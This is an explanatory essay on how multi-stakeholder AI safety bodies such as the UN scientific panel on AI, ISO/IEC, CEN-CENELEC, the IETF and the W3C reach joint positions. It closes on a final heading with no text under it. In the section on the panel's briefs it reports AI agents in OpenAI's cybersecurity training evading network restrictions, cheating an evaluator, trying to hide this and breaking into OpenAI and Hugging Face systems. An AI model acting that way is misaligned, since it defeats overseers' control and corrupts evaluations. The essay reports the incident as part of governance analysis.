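# How multi-stakeholder AI safety bodies reach a joint position

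## What a joint position is and why it is hard to reach on AI safety

On 28 July 2026, employees of the largest AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who did not believe the pace was dangerous yet, and his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who called the industry's course "insane and suicidal" (comments from the statement's website, copied in akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

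A joint position is a text that a group issues in the name of all its members: a report, a standard, a code, a pledge or an open statement. A multi-stakeholder body has members from several kinds of organisation, such as companies, governments, universities and campaign groups. One example is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members come from academia, industry, civil society and the technical community, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were not a multi-stakeholder group, since they all worked for AI companies. They shared much of the same technical knowledge but still interpreted the situation in opposite ways. When a body also includes regulators and campaigners, its members start even further from agreement.

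Groups still seek a joint position because one agreed text has uses that separate opinions lack. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) describes how legislators who lack the time and expertise to write detailed rules hand the work to technical bodies and industry groups. Those bodies then have to give a single answer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had another reason for signing the July statement. He thought it would help establish common knowledge, because each company would learn that the others also saw a possible need to coordinate.

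### Five kinds of output

| Output | Who speaks | What adoption means | What force the text has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Experts, each in a personal capacity | The experts broadly agree with the findings | None in law; governments use it as evidence |
| Technical standard | A standards organisation, through its members or through national standards bodies | The participants reach consensus under the organisation's rules | Voluntary, unless a government writes it into law |
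| Code of practice | The experts who draft it, then the companies that sign | A public authority accepts the text and each company signs for itself | Voluntary, but signing can help a company show that it meets a law |
| Company pledge | Executives, on behalf of their companies | Each company signs | A public promise, with no legal penalty of its own |
| Open statement | Individuals, usually for themselves | Each person adds a name | None; any effect comes from who signed and how many |

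The last column can change over time. Standards organisations such as ISO and IEC adopt their texts mainly by voluntary consensus, but governments can then write those texts into law, as *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) explains. The European Union has a regular route for this, called the harmonised standard. The European Commission requests the standard, and once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law in question. Pledges can also become law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, created no new regulatory requirements, but its signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Members who bargain over a voluntary text may therefore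 be bargaining over a future law, so it is reasonable for them to fight over its wording as if it were one.

The kind of output a body produces also limits what its members can put in it. The UN panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. According to the UN transcript of the panel's launch briefing, reporters asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, answered that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to supply evidence. The signers of an open statement don't have this worry, since they usually come together to ask for something.

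### Unanimity, consensus and majority

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter to anyone who has to judge how much support a text really had. Unanimity means that every member votes for the text, so one refusal is enough to stop it. Consensus means general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points: a member may dislike several paragraphs, say so, and let the text through. A majority is more than half of the votes, and the members who lost may remain flatly opposed. (Standards organisations define consensus more formally, and the choice between these rules is a subject of its own.)

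The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 shows how loosely the terms for agreement are used. In its disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, called the contents "the minimum we all agree on", which comes close to claiming unanimity. The disclaimer is the safer guide because it is the panel's own published account of what its members accepted. An earlier UN advisory body used almost the same disclaimer in *Governing AI for Humanity*, but claimed a "majority consensus". That phrase could mean that most members voted in favour or that nobody objected strongly, and readers cannot tell which.

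Seeking wide agreement affects what a report says as well as how much support it gets. Ressa told reporters that a group of 40 builds toward the centre because the most contested findings demand the most evidence and negotiation, and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". On the same day, the two co-chairs released a separate personal message, which the United Nations (2026) announced alongside the report. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes them as writing that the race for advantage was "leading the world into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". A mild passage in a consensus text may reflect mild views among the members or strong views that they could not reconcile.

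### Four sources of disagreement

*Coordinated Pausing* cites an early survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" in a model. If a body tried to adopt that statement, four members could still object for different reasons. One might doubt that models will have such capabilities for many years. Another might expect them soon but think the medical benefits are worth the danger. A third might work for a company that would lose its lead by pausing. The fourth might want to know what "sufficiently" means. Their objections are about facts, values, interests and wording respectively, so an argument that satisfies one of them would not satisfy the others.

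In AI safety, disagreement about facts is mostly about how likely a harm is. Among the signers of the July statement, Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and thought the means of controlling it were not on track to be ready. Nate Kratzer, also of Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but the risk of catastrophe was still high enough to take seriously. Model tests, incident records and forecasts that are later scored can help resolve such disagreements, but this evidence is slow to arrive. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late to use it. A body with a deadline will often have to publish while its members still disagree about the odds. It then does better to publish the range of their estimates than to call the risk "significant", a word that a member who puts the chance at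 2% and one who puts it at 50% can both accept.

More evidence does not settle disagreements about values. Two members may agree that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping somebody cause mass deaths, and still differ over whether anyone may run that risk for the sake of cheaper medicine. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) treats safety thresholds for the most capable models as a matter of risk appetite and values, and therefore assigns them to a small group of like-minded governments. Globally inclusive bodies would take on work such as shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The paper rates the small group high on speed of response but low on legitimacy, a weakness because excluding those who disagree does not end the disagreement. A body that wants to include them has to choose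 openly, by voting, trading one clause for another, or naming the authority that will set the threshold.

People's values also determine which harms they put first. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports that participants at a multi-stakeholder meeting in February 2026 broadly agreed on goals such as transparency and preventing harm, but could not agree on which harms to prioritize. Many, particularly those from the Global South and those who work directly with victims, wanted to start with harms already under way, such as discriminatory systems and misinformation. They worried that these harms would be neglected if attention went to long-term threats from the most advanced models.

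Parties' interests conflict when a rule would cost some of them more than others. The White House Accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Incumbent Advantage*, published in the opinion newsletter AI Central, argued that all six signatories already had these, so a similar law would put the full expense of building them on smaller competitors and on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The newsletter also accuses the large companies of planning this outcome. That charge is harder to establish, but the difference in cost would exist whatever their motives. Countries' interests conflict in a similar way. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed the July statement but added that the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while its competitors advance.

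Members seldom admit to arguing from self-interest, so this source of disagreement is hard to identify from outside. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not sign an industry letter in favour of open-weight models and published its own position three days later, as Simon Willison noted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about authoritarian governments and about misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Anthropic also earns its money from closed models. The stated concerns may be sincere even where a commercial interest exists, and a chair cannot tell how much each motive matters. A chair can ask members to declare their stakes, answer the stated argument on its merits, and then change how the burden is shared, through lighter duties for small developers, a shared fund for audits, or an obligation that starts only when rivals accept the same one.

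The last source is terminology. Two members may disagree without knowing it, or think they disagree when they don't. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, reprinted by the Center for AI Safety, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. Its signers meant AI with abilities beyond those of humans, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). In the White House Accord a year later, "super intelligence" refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Anyone who applied the Accord's meaning to the 2025 statement would read it as a call to ban all AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order issued the same day as the Accord told officials to propose a federal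 definition within 60 days, so the companies signed before the government had defined the term.

"Safe", "severe" and "frontier" cause the same trouble less visibly. The remedy is to define the term, or to check whether members classify a few concrete cases the same way. But a precise definition can lose signatures, and people who want the same outcome disagree about whether to accept that. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, objected that readers would take the phrase "address emerging risks" in the July statement to mean today's security failures, while some signers meant the replacement of humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi and quotes Soares in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible. He said this was deliberate and defended it because plainer words would have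 lost signatures. Such a phrase can work in a statement meant to show how widely people share a concern, but a standard that an auditor must apply needs more precise terms.

In practice, a disagreement can have several sources at once. Luke Bennett of Anthropic wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", while Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good without proper care. They may disagree about facts or about values. One way to find out is to ask both what they expect to happen under a badly designed slowdown. If their forecasts match, more evidence will not bring them to agreement. It is usually best to start by comparing definitions, since members who use a term differently cannot tell whether they disagree about anything else. But joint work need not wait until definitions are settled. Participants at the February meeting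 complained of "definitional paralysis", and the advice there was to start joint work on harms that communities already suffer without waiting for agreement on concepts.

### Three tests of coherence

A joint position is coherent when its parts do not contradict one another and its members would apply it to the same case in the same way. Three tests bring this out:

1. No clause contradicts another.
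2. Given the same case, the members would reach the same decision under the text.
3. The text still settles something once its vague words are removed.

The third test is needed because a vague statement can easily pass the first. "AI should be safe", for example, passes because it contradicts nothing. A reader can apply the third test by replacing each vague word with a blank and checking whether the remaining text still requires, forbids or requests anything specific.

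"Pacing the Frontier" does fairly well. It contains no contradiction, because its signers asked for preparation and left the decision to slow down for later. That let Sawyer sign beside David Clyde of OpenAI, who was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Lauren Deason of Meta thought the idea of deliberately pacing the frontier needed much more clarity, but even without that clarity, the US government can grant or refuse the signers' request to support an international effort. The statement is weakest on the second test. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, who wanted binding regulatory oversight now, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who hoped the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive", both signed. If Washington proposed a compulsory licence for training the largest models, they might well give opposite answers.

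A text can do much worse than this and still win every vote. Take an invented sentence:

> Developers must not release a frontier model that poses a severe risk, but may release any model that brings significant benefits.

A campaign group votes for the sentence because of its first half, a company because of its second, and a government official because of the balance, so the vote is unanimous. Then a developer finishes a model that speeds up vaccine design and also gives a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus. If the risk is severe and the benefits are significant, the sentence both forbids and permits the release, so it fails the first test. It fails the second because the campaign group would block the model and the company would release it. It fails the third because, with "frontier", "severe" and "significant" replaced by blanks, it leads to no decision about this model or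 any other.

The members could fix the sentence by naming an outside evaluator, a specific laboratory task, and the largest improvement in a novice's success rate they will tolerate. They would then probably lose the unanimous vote. Scientists would dispute whether the task predicts real attacks, the campaign group would want a stricter limit, and the company would ask who pays the evaluator.

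## Choosing the members and the question

Before the scientists, the campaign group and the company in that example can argue over the limit, whoever convenes the body has to choose them as members and give them that question. These choices are hard to undo, because members rarely volunteer to give up a seat and people soon start to defend a mandate that leaves out an awkward subject. The UN's scientific panel on AI is a good example, because governments settled some of these choices in detail and left others entirely to the panel.

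### Speaking for an organisation or for oneself

Representative members speak for the organisation that sent them, while personal members speak only for themselves. Representatives suit pledges and codes, which somebody must carry out, because they can commit their organisations. If a company's representative accepts an outside audit, the company has accepted it, and the campaigners have gained something in return for their own concessions. But representatives must clear wording with lawyers and superiors, and they can rarely concede in a meeting that the other side is right. Personal members can change their minds quickly, though what they agree on binds nobody, including their employers. They suit scientific assessments, since a finding loses much of its value if its author needed permission for it.

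The founding resolution of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity for three years. Each has also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the panel's preliminary report. This promise cannot cover opinions that people form over years in a job, or what others assume about them.

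Joëlle Barral, for example, sits on the panel and leads AI research at Google DeepMind. In September 2026 a reporter asked her about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI developers thought the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, which introduced her as a Google DeepMind executive. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, made a similar complaint at the same event about talk that swings between extinction and indifference, so a person can evidently hold this view without working for an AI company. Someone who read only Barral's remark could not have judged that, and might have attributed the remark to her job.

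### An open call and a closed list

An open body admits anyone who meets a basic condition, such as signing a cooperation agreement. Nobody can then accuse the convener of choosing members to get a particular answer, and the body attracts people the convener had never heard of. The drawback is that small organisations lack the paid policy staff needed to attend every meeting. A convener can correct for this by selecting the members, but will then be blamed for the selection.

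The UN combined an open call with government nominations. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 of them for the General Assembly to appoint. The resolution required him to look for expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

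The Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. The list passed by 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States against it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated.

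The American vote matters because so much of what the panel studies is in the United States. The panel cites estimates that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand information, so the panel depends on what companies and governments choose to release. It can still synthesise existing research, which is its mandate. Such a vote would be a much bigger problem for a body that had to write rules for American companies.

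### Balance between regions and sectors

The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality and no more than two with the same affiliation. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with 37 nationalities among them. China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

A member's nationality doesn't always show which country they have recent experience of. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, the experts from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities. Counting the two Americans and Salesforce's Italian chief scientist, who is also a professor at Stanford, at least seven of the 40 members hold posts in the United States. Scientists who emigrate may still know their home country's problems very well, and other members, such as those from Uganda, Brazil and South Africa, work at universities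 at home. But a convener who wants people with daily experience of a region could limit how many members work in any one country, as well as how many are its citizens.

The resolution does not limit how many members can come from any one sector. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The membership list includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and a managing director of Sberbank, the Russian bank behind the GigaChat models. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

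People who build AI systems know things about them that outsiders don't and can tell colleagues when a proposed finding is technically wrong, but their employers have money at stake. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* aims to use their knowledge while limiting industry's influence. Its expert committee would consist of people with no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would advise through a separate council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. This looks like the safer design, but it might exclude many of the best-informed candidates from the committee, because industry pays for so much AI research.

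Excluding company staff would also leave industry able to influence a panel through its evidence, since even a panel made up entirely of professors would have to read the same test results. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but bases many of its claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

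### Money and conflicts of interest

Candidates for the panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be published, but it does request that donors make their contributions public. The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector.

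Tucker and colleagues consider this too little. The report gives no amounts or conditions for the donations and no declarations for individual members. They state plainly that this is not evidence of capture, meaning control of the panel by the interests it assesses. Their argument is that outsiders have no means of checking. They compare three existing systems:

- The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database.
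- The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The climate panel keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

They prefer the first, together with a committee that can make a member step aside from a topic. An advantage of the third system is that people may admit more to a private committee than to the public, but outsiders must then trust the committee.

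A box on open-source AI in the preliminary report shows what such a committee would be for. In it, the panel credits Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat, among other models, and three of the panel's members work for those companies. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the box also names competitors' models and any such list would probably include at least Llama and Gemma. But a reader would still like to know whether those three members drafted it.

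In September, Ahmed (2026) made a sharper accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleging close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. But four days earlier, the panel had published a brief on a security breach by OpenAI's AI agents, in which it questioned how companies train such agents. The brief is hard to reconcile with a panel that protects OpenAI, but it doesn't disprove the accusation, since a funder's influence could also show in the topics that a body never takes up.

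Governments review drafts of the climate panel's reports and approve its summary, and its assessment cycles last six or seven years. The UN resolution gives them no comparable step for the AI panel, which says that its findings need no UN approval. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that his side wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and that richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for it. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping the large technology companies at a distance, but he doubts that the panel can do so with four of their employees on it. Independence from governments has let the panel respond to events within months, but the panel lacks the legitimacy that their involvement would bring.

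The UN's own staff could also influence the panel. Its secretariat sits within the UN's digital technology office, which has policy aims of its own, and Tucker and colleagues want the two firmly separated. Some separation already exists, since the staff who help with drafting are answerable to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only for administration.

### How much to ask

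A narrow question makes it possible for the convener to choose members who suit it, and for the members to finish. A broad question attracts people who care about different harms, and makes it harder to praise a benefit without considering the harm that comes with it. Secretary-General António Guterres told the panel at its first meeting, in March 2026, that its mandate was "intentionally broad", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The members then had about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and about 60 online meetings, to cover seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety.

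The panel had a broad subject and little time, so it had to set priorities. Tucker and colleagues object that it gave prominence to catastrophic risk and the most advanced models and less attention to harms from existing systems, an order that resembles the research interests of some well-known members. They don't question those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked the topics. The request is reasonable because the resolution sets no order of priority that the panel could cite as justification.

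The resolution's one firm limit is that the panel may not deal with military AI. The panel can therefore assess whether a chatbot might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but not whether it might help a military make one. The exclusion may have been necessary to get every government to accept the panel. It can also explain why a report on the risks of AI contains little about states' weapons.

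The rule that the panel must inform policy without prescribing it is harder to apply. Its preliminary report calls for more sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and describes a platform based at the UN as "one promising option". That is not formally a recommendation, but many readers will take it as one, and the UN created and staffs the panel. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that informing policy cannot be separated from prescribing it, because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already a political act. He is right about the choice of topics, but the rule still has some effect on the text, because it lets 40 scientists report a finding without first agreeing on a law.

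In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took on a much narrower question. Its July plans had mentioned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but the first brief to appear, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was about a single incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broken into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that halting the incident gave no assurance that people would keep control of more capable agents. It declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, and reviewed methods from aviation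 and nuclear power as options without recommending any.

The members could reach a definite finding quickly because they had one incident and a fixed set of disclosures to examine, but the speed meant less checking. The panel released the brief as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. At the end of September, this was still the only brief on the panel's website. The first full report is due in 2027, when the General Assembly can also revisit the panel's terms.

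### "Broad, but not unilateral"

The General Assembly's resolution told the panel to elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and allowed it to form working groups. It left out the rules of procedure, including how the 40 members should adopt a text. Oweke attributes this to governments failing to agree on detailed principles and settling for a vague resolution. Leaving the rules to the members prevents governments from using procedure to steer the findings. But the members then have to agree on rules while they are writing, when each of them can guess which rule would favour their own view.

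The panel's description of its agreement in July does not show what rule it used. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral", which means one-sided, makes little sense here and was probably meant to be "unanimous". The same word appears in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report that had proposed the panel, and wording borrowed from an earlier report is weak evidence of how the members reached agreement.

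Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority views. This fits the panel's description of its mandate, which includes documenting disagreements among scientists. But they overstate their case when they quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote only that no member is expected to, so some may. The panel's *FAQ* covers disclosure, the secretariat and outside consultation, but gives no method for settling disputes between members.

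### When members leave

The members of the Partnership on AI are organisations. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and universities and campaign groups joined them. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020. It wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult campaigners systematically. By then Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and the companies were unlikely to support one.

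Access Now had joined to change how companies behave, but the Partnership mainly produces voluntary guidance. The UN panel cites the Partnership's 2023 advice on releasing large AI models, and in 2025 the Partnership published a report on detecting failures in AI agents as they happen. But neither the citation nor the report shows that a company changed its behavior, so Access Now's complaint still applies to any group that joins with the same aim.

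In 2014 an agency of the US Commerce Department brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a code of conduct for commercial facial recognition. Nine privacy and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, walked out in June 2015 after the industry side would not accept one basic rule, that a company should get a person's consent before using the technology to identify them by name as they walk down a public street. The talks continued and produced voluntary recommendations a year later, but nobody could claim that privacy advocates had agreed to them.

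The US AI Safety Institute Consortium avoided this kind of rupture because its members never had to agree on a text. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Members signed research agreements with NIST and were to help it with guidelines on testing models, managing risks and labelling AI-generated content. NIST published guidance in its own name, so members did not have to endorse it.

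The arrangement also left the government in control of the mandate. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST, under a new administration, had sent members a revised agreement that dropped the references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Members who disliked the changes could object individually or leave, but they had no jointly agreed text to hold the government to.

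### Signs of a bad choice

If an outsider can predict the conclusion from the list of members before drafting begins, the convener has in effect chosen it. It helps to write down who would have to act on the text, who would suffer if it were wrong, and who knows enough to prove it wrong, then check that each is on the list. The facial recognition talks would have passed this check, since they included both companies and privacy advocates. They ran into trouble because nobody had found out early enough whether the companies could accept any consent rule. A convener can often learn this in a week of private calls by asking each prospective member about the plainest case.

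Other signs take longer to appear. Organisations start to send junior staff who cannot commit them to anything. Members argue about the body's purpose when they should be drafting, or repeatedly go beyond the mandate, usually because they think a different question needs an answer. A single resignation may reflect only one group's strategy, but if all the members of one kind leave together, the body is more likely to be at fault. If critics discuss who wrote a report more than what it contains, as Tucker and colleagues did a week after the UN panel's report came out, the convener has probably published too little about how it chose and checked the authors.

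## Choosing the rule by which the body decides

The members of the UN panel had to agree on how to make decisions while they were already writing. Standards organisations settle their decision rule long before drafting begins and publish it in enough detail for an outsider to recompute a result, so their rulebooks are useful even to bodies that will never write a standard. The choice of rule affects bargaining from the first meeting, because members who know they can block a text have less reason to compromise.

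### Consensus followed by a ballot

ISO and IEC, which publish most formal international standards, use both a chair's judgement and a vote to decide. Their members are national standards bodies, and those that commit to a committee's work are called its participating members. The committee circulates drafts for comment, each for at least eight weeks, until its chair judges that there is consensus. ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus in their current directives as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

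This wording gives the chair a lot of discretion. Opposition counts as sustained only if objectors state it at a minuted meeting, an important part of an affected interest maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the others have agreed. The committee's leaders decide which interests are affected and whether the objectors are an important part of them. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they may record it and proceed without resolving it. The objectors may appeal. If there is doubt about consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can be enough to move the draft forward.

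The national bodies then vote, for 12 weeks on the enquiry draft and usually for another six on the final draft. Each ballot has the same two tests:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than one-quarter of all the votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither does a "no" without technical comments. Nobody may vote "yes" on condition that the text changes.

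### Votes weighted by population

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, with members from 34 countries. Their committee chairs must try for unanimity and then for consensus. If both fail, a majority of the members can send the draft forward, and the committee records any sustained opposition. A 12-week public enquiry with a vote follows, and then normally an eight-week formal vote on the final text. The 2026 regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026) set a different threshold for each organisation:

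- In CEN, at least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted.
- In CENELEC, more than half of the votes cast must be in favour, along with at least 71% of the weighted votes. The weights run from 3 for Iceland and Malta to 29 for the largest countries.

Neither organisation counts abstentions.

CEN counts votes twice on standards that the European Commission has requested, once for all members and once for only the 29 from the European Economic Area. The second count excludes Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. CEN's *Voting policy* traces this double count to a 2022 EU regulation. If only the European Economic Area count is positive, the standard passes. If only the count of all members is positive, the decision goes to a technical board, and if the board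 reaches no consensus, the European Economic Area members make the final decision by weighted vote. Germany, France and Italy together have 46% of that group's population, so under CEN's rule they can block any standard the Commission has requested.

A member that loses the vote must usually still adopt the European standard as its national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Members outside the European Economic Area are exempt if they did not vote in favour and the text passed only on the narrower count.

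### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has participants instead of members, so it would be hard to say who was entitled to vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains how IETF working groups are supposed to decide. The chair looks for objections and checks whether the group has dealt with each one. If the group has understood an objection, weighed it and given a reason for going ahead anyway, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.

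The number of people on each side therefore matters very little. In one of Resnick's examples, 100 people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. Nobody answers the warning, so there is no consensus. In another, a handful of experts have answered an objector, who then recruits 100 colleagues to repeat the complaint. If they don't reply when the chair asks for new information, the chair may find rough consensus despite their objections. This protects a group from a company that can send a hundred employees to a meeting.

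Resnick also recommends that the chair ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" This is more likely to bring out the serious problems than "Is everyone OK with choice A?", which invites people to mention whatever they dislike. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask participants to hum for or against a proposal, which shows roughly where opinion lies and gives the chair a place to start the discussion. Chairs are not supposed to treat the hum as a vote, though Resnick complains that many do.

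Resnick warns against two kinds of false agreement. Objectors may tire and give up, or two sides may each drop an objection to the other's proposal so that both flawed proposals go into the text. In either case the problem remains. The first warning matters for AI safety bodies because a small campaign group may stop objecting when it can no longer afford to attend. Under his approach, the other participants must still answer the point it raised.

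The second warning applies less well outside engineering. If a company and a campaign group disagree about who should pay for audits, trading one clause for another may be the fairest settlement available. Rough consensus is also harder to apply to disagreements about values. A chair can judge whether the group has answered a claim that a test doesn't work, but the group can't answer a member's objection that a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass deaths is too high in the same way. A chair who declares that objection settled has chosen the acceptable risk for everyone.

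### A final decision by the chair

Under this rule the members advise and the chair decides, as in the International AI Safety Report, whose chair has the last word on its content. While an IETF chair can conclude that the group isn't ready, this chair can choose a text even when important objections remain open, so the body will produce something by its deadline. The result depends heavily on whether members trust the chair, and under a good procedure the chair must publish reasons for the decision.

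The "Do Not Track" working group shows what can happen when a body's members don't accept its decision. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, brought together browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates to define a browser signal asking websites not to track a user, and to specify how websites should respond. When members could not agree, the chairs collected written objections to each option and picked the one with the weakest objections.

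In July 2013 the chairs used this method to reject the advertising industry's draft as the basis for further work. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford, resigned at the end of the month because he saw no workable path to consensus. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main coalition, left in September. The group continued without them and closed in January 2019, when too few companies had adopted the signal to justify making it a full standard.

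The chairs may well have judged the objections correctly. But the signal was only a request that websites stop tracking, so it needed the cooperation of the companies whose draft had lost. Those companies could have ignored it whichever decision rule the group had used.

### One ballot under four rules

Suppose a body is voting on the repaired release rule, which includes an outside evaluator, a laboratory task and a limit on help to novices. All 30 members are participating members in ISO's sense. Of these, 18 vote for the rule, 6 vote against it and 6 abstain. The opponents argue that the laboratory task does not predict real attacks.

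| Rule | 18 for, 6 against, 6 abstaining | One abstainer switches to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC ballot | Passes, with 75% for and 25% against | Fails, with 72% for and 28% against |
| CEN weighted vote | Passes if the supporters have at least 65% of the voting countries' population | Still has enough votes, but the population test becomes harder |
| Rough consensus | Passes if the group has answered the point about real attacks | No change unless the new opponent raises a new point |
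| Chair's decision | The chair decides | The chair decides |

Under the ISO/IEC rule, the text first passes with no votes to spare, then fails despite having well over two-thirds in favour. The limit on opposition decides both results. If all the voters are participating members, a text with no more than a quarter against it must have at least three-quarters in favour, so the two-thirds test is redundant.

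Votes from national bodies that don't participate in the committee count only toward the limit on opposition, but they can be enough to pass a text that would otherwise fail. Three more "yes" votes from such bodies would lower the seven opponents' share to 7 of 28, exactly 25%. The text would also pass if one of the seven gave no technical reason, since that vote would not count.

If the 30 are members of CEN, the text has enough votes in favour, and its 60% would still be enough if all six abstainers switched to "no". The result then depends on which countries object. If the original six opponents are CEN's six smallest countries, the text passes whichever 18 others support it, but if they include Germany, France and Italy, it always fails, because even the most populous set of 18 supporters would reach only 64.4% of the population.

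In CENELEC, where large countries have less weight, the same 24 votes would make up 72.8% of the weighted vote and the draft would pass. A joint committee of the two organisations assigns each draft to one of them, and can move it to the other by a simple majority if it thinks the content belongs there. In a close case, that administrative choice could decide whether the draft passes.

### Speed, blocking and the temptation to leave

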